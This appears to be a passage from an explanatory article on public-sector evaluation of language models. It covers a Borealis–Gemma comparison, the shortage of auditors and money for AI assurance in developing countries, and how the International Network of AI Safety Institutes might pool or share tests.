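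Gautam and colleagues then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 on 36 public-sector scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 43.7 and failed severely in 15.3 percent of conversations, while the largest Gemma model scored 37.7 and failed severely in 22.8 percent. But Borealis had slightly more severe failures than Gemma in the scenarios about language. The smaller 12-billion-parameter Borealis scored 42.3, so an authority with limited hardware would lose little performance by choosing it.

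These scores can't be treated as pass marks, because a different auditor would change them and a different set of 36 scenarios could change the gap between the models. Running the same scenarios ten times can't show how much the choice of scenarios matters. Gautam and colleagues also checked their judges against a stronger model, GPT-5, rather than against people. A human check seems essential after the Japanese results, and they list it as a next step. An Indian state could use the same method in Santali, but it would first need to find an auditor and a judge that understand the language well enough.

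The tool's other advantage is that all three models can run on the authority's own machines. A realistic test may include internal policies, details of how the authority detects fraud, or conversations based on real cases. Sending these to a company's servers could breach data-protection rules. Running the models in-house requires a powerful computer, because the compressed model used as auditor and judge in the comparison needs roughly 70 gigabytes of memory. A large public agency could afford such a computer, and small agencies could share one.

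### Countries with few auditors

Money and equipment are harder to find in many developing countries. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Asia, Africa and Latin America, then wrote a study of the problem for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The study, published in February 2026, uses "assurance" to mean both assessing whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result.

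Dias puts the initial public allocations for trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The UK's institute received $65 million in 2025, and Canada's received $36.5 million. India's support for Sarvam alone is worth more than ten times the country's initial safety allocation.

Computing power is scarce too. Three-quarters of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters is in the United States, and renting chips from Google's cloud costs between $500 and $64,000 a month. One large American benchmark of 30 models used 19,500 hours of chip time and cost $38,000 in fees for closed models. But a government choosing an assistant doesn't need a test that big. The network's exercise produced at most about 14,000 answers, which take little computing power to generate but a lot of people's time to read.

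The shortage of skilled people is therefore more serious. An auditor may need to know statistics, programming, local law and the subject of the test, and people with this knowledge can often earn more abroad. Bodies that already certify other products lack the staff to add AI. There is also little paid work for auditors, since few developing countries require audits and few have many developers of their own. One interviewee said most demand came from companies that had foreign clients and wanted to meet foreign rules such as the EU's.

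Dias recommends that each country first decide which risks matter most there, then choose suitable methods, train people, set criteria and work with other countries. Several of the proposals are inexpensive, such as adapting free testing software and sharing datasets. The Indian group Tattle Civic Tech used MLCommons' categories and worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others to write roughly 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes. Dias also wants assessors from poorer countries to have more influence over international standards, because expensive professional qualifications could put local auditors out of business.

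Where testing models is too difficult, Dias suggests starting with a review of how organisations manage their AI. This is a sensible first step because a reviewer doesn't need to rent chips to check who approved a system, but it won't show whether a model gives wrong answers about pensions. A country with very little money might do better to pay ten native speakers for a week of testing before paying for a management certificate.

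### Pooled tests and national control

Joint testing helps with several of these shortages. A small institute gets prompts, software and instructions that it couldn't have produced alone, and it can borrow speakers of a language from other institutes. Foreign testers are also less likely to protect a country's favoured lab. South Korea's science ministry would find it harder to ignore a poor safety result if the Japanese and Australian institutes had found the same thing.

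But the network has so far been careful not to embarrass anyone. It hid which scores belonged to Mistral, a company supported by France, one of the network's members. Vij and colleagues don't explain why, though it may have been because they were testing the method. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be as open as possible, except about details that would help an attacker. That exception wouldn't cover the models' names.

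Governments have a stronger reason to be careful about models they haven't released. A foreign institute that tested one would learn its weaknesses before the developer could fix them, and the institute's government may be a commercial or military rival. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, which gives other governments less reason to assume that access will be mutual. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had already urged the network's members to settle what kinds of information they should share.

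This worry mostly does not apply to open-weight models such as Sarvam-105B, K2 Think and Mistral Large 4, which any member of the network could test now. The harder cases are unreleased models and systems connected to private records, such as the Aadhaar authority's fraud alerts.

When a model can't be shared with foreign institutes, they could share the test instead. A foreign institute would send its prompts and grading rules, and the host country would run them on its own machines and send back only the scores and a sample of harmless answers. The host could cheat by testing a safer version or by training the model on the prompts. Foreign observers could reduce the first risk, and new prompts for each test would reduce the second. The results would still be weaker evidence than a test the foreign institute ran itself, but much better than a private test by the ministry that paid for the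 model.

India would also be useful to the network. Telugu is one of India's major languages, but the network's Telugu results depend on the judgement of a single native speaker working for Canada's institute.
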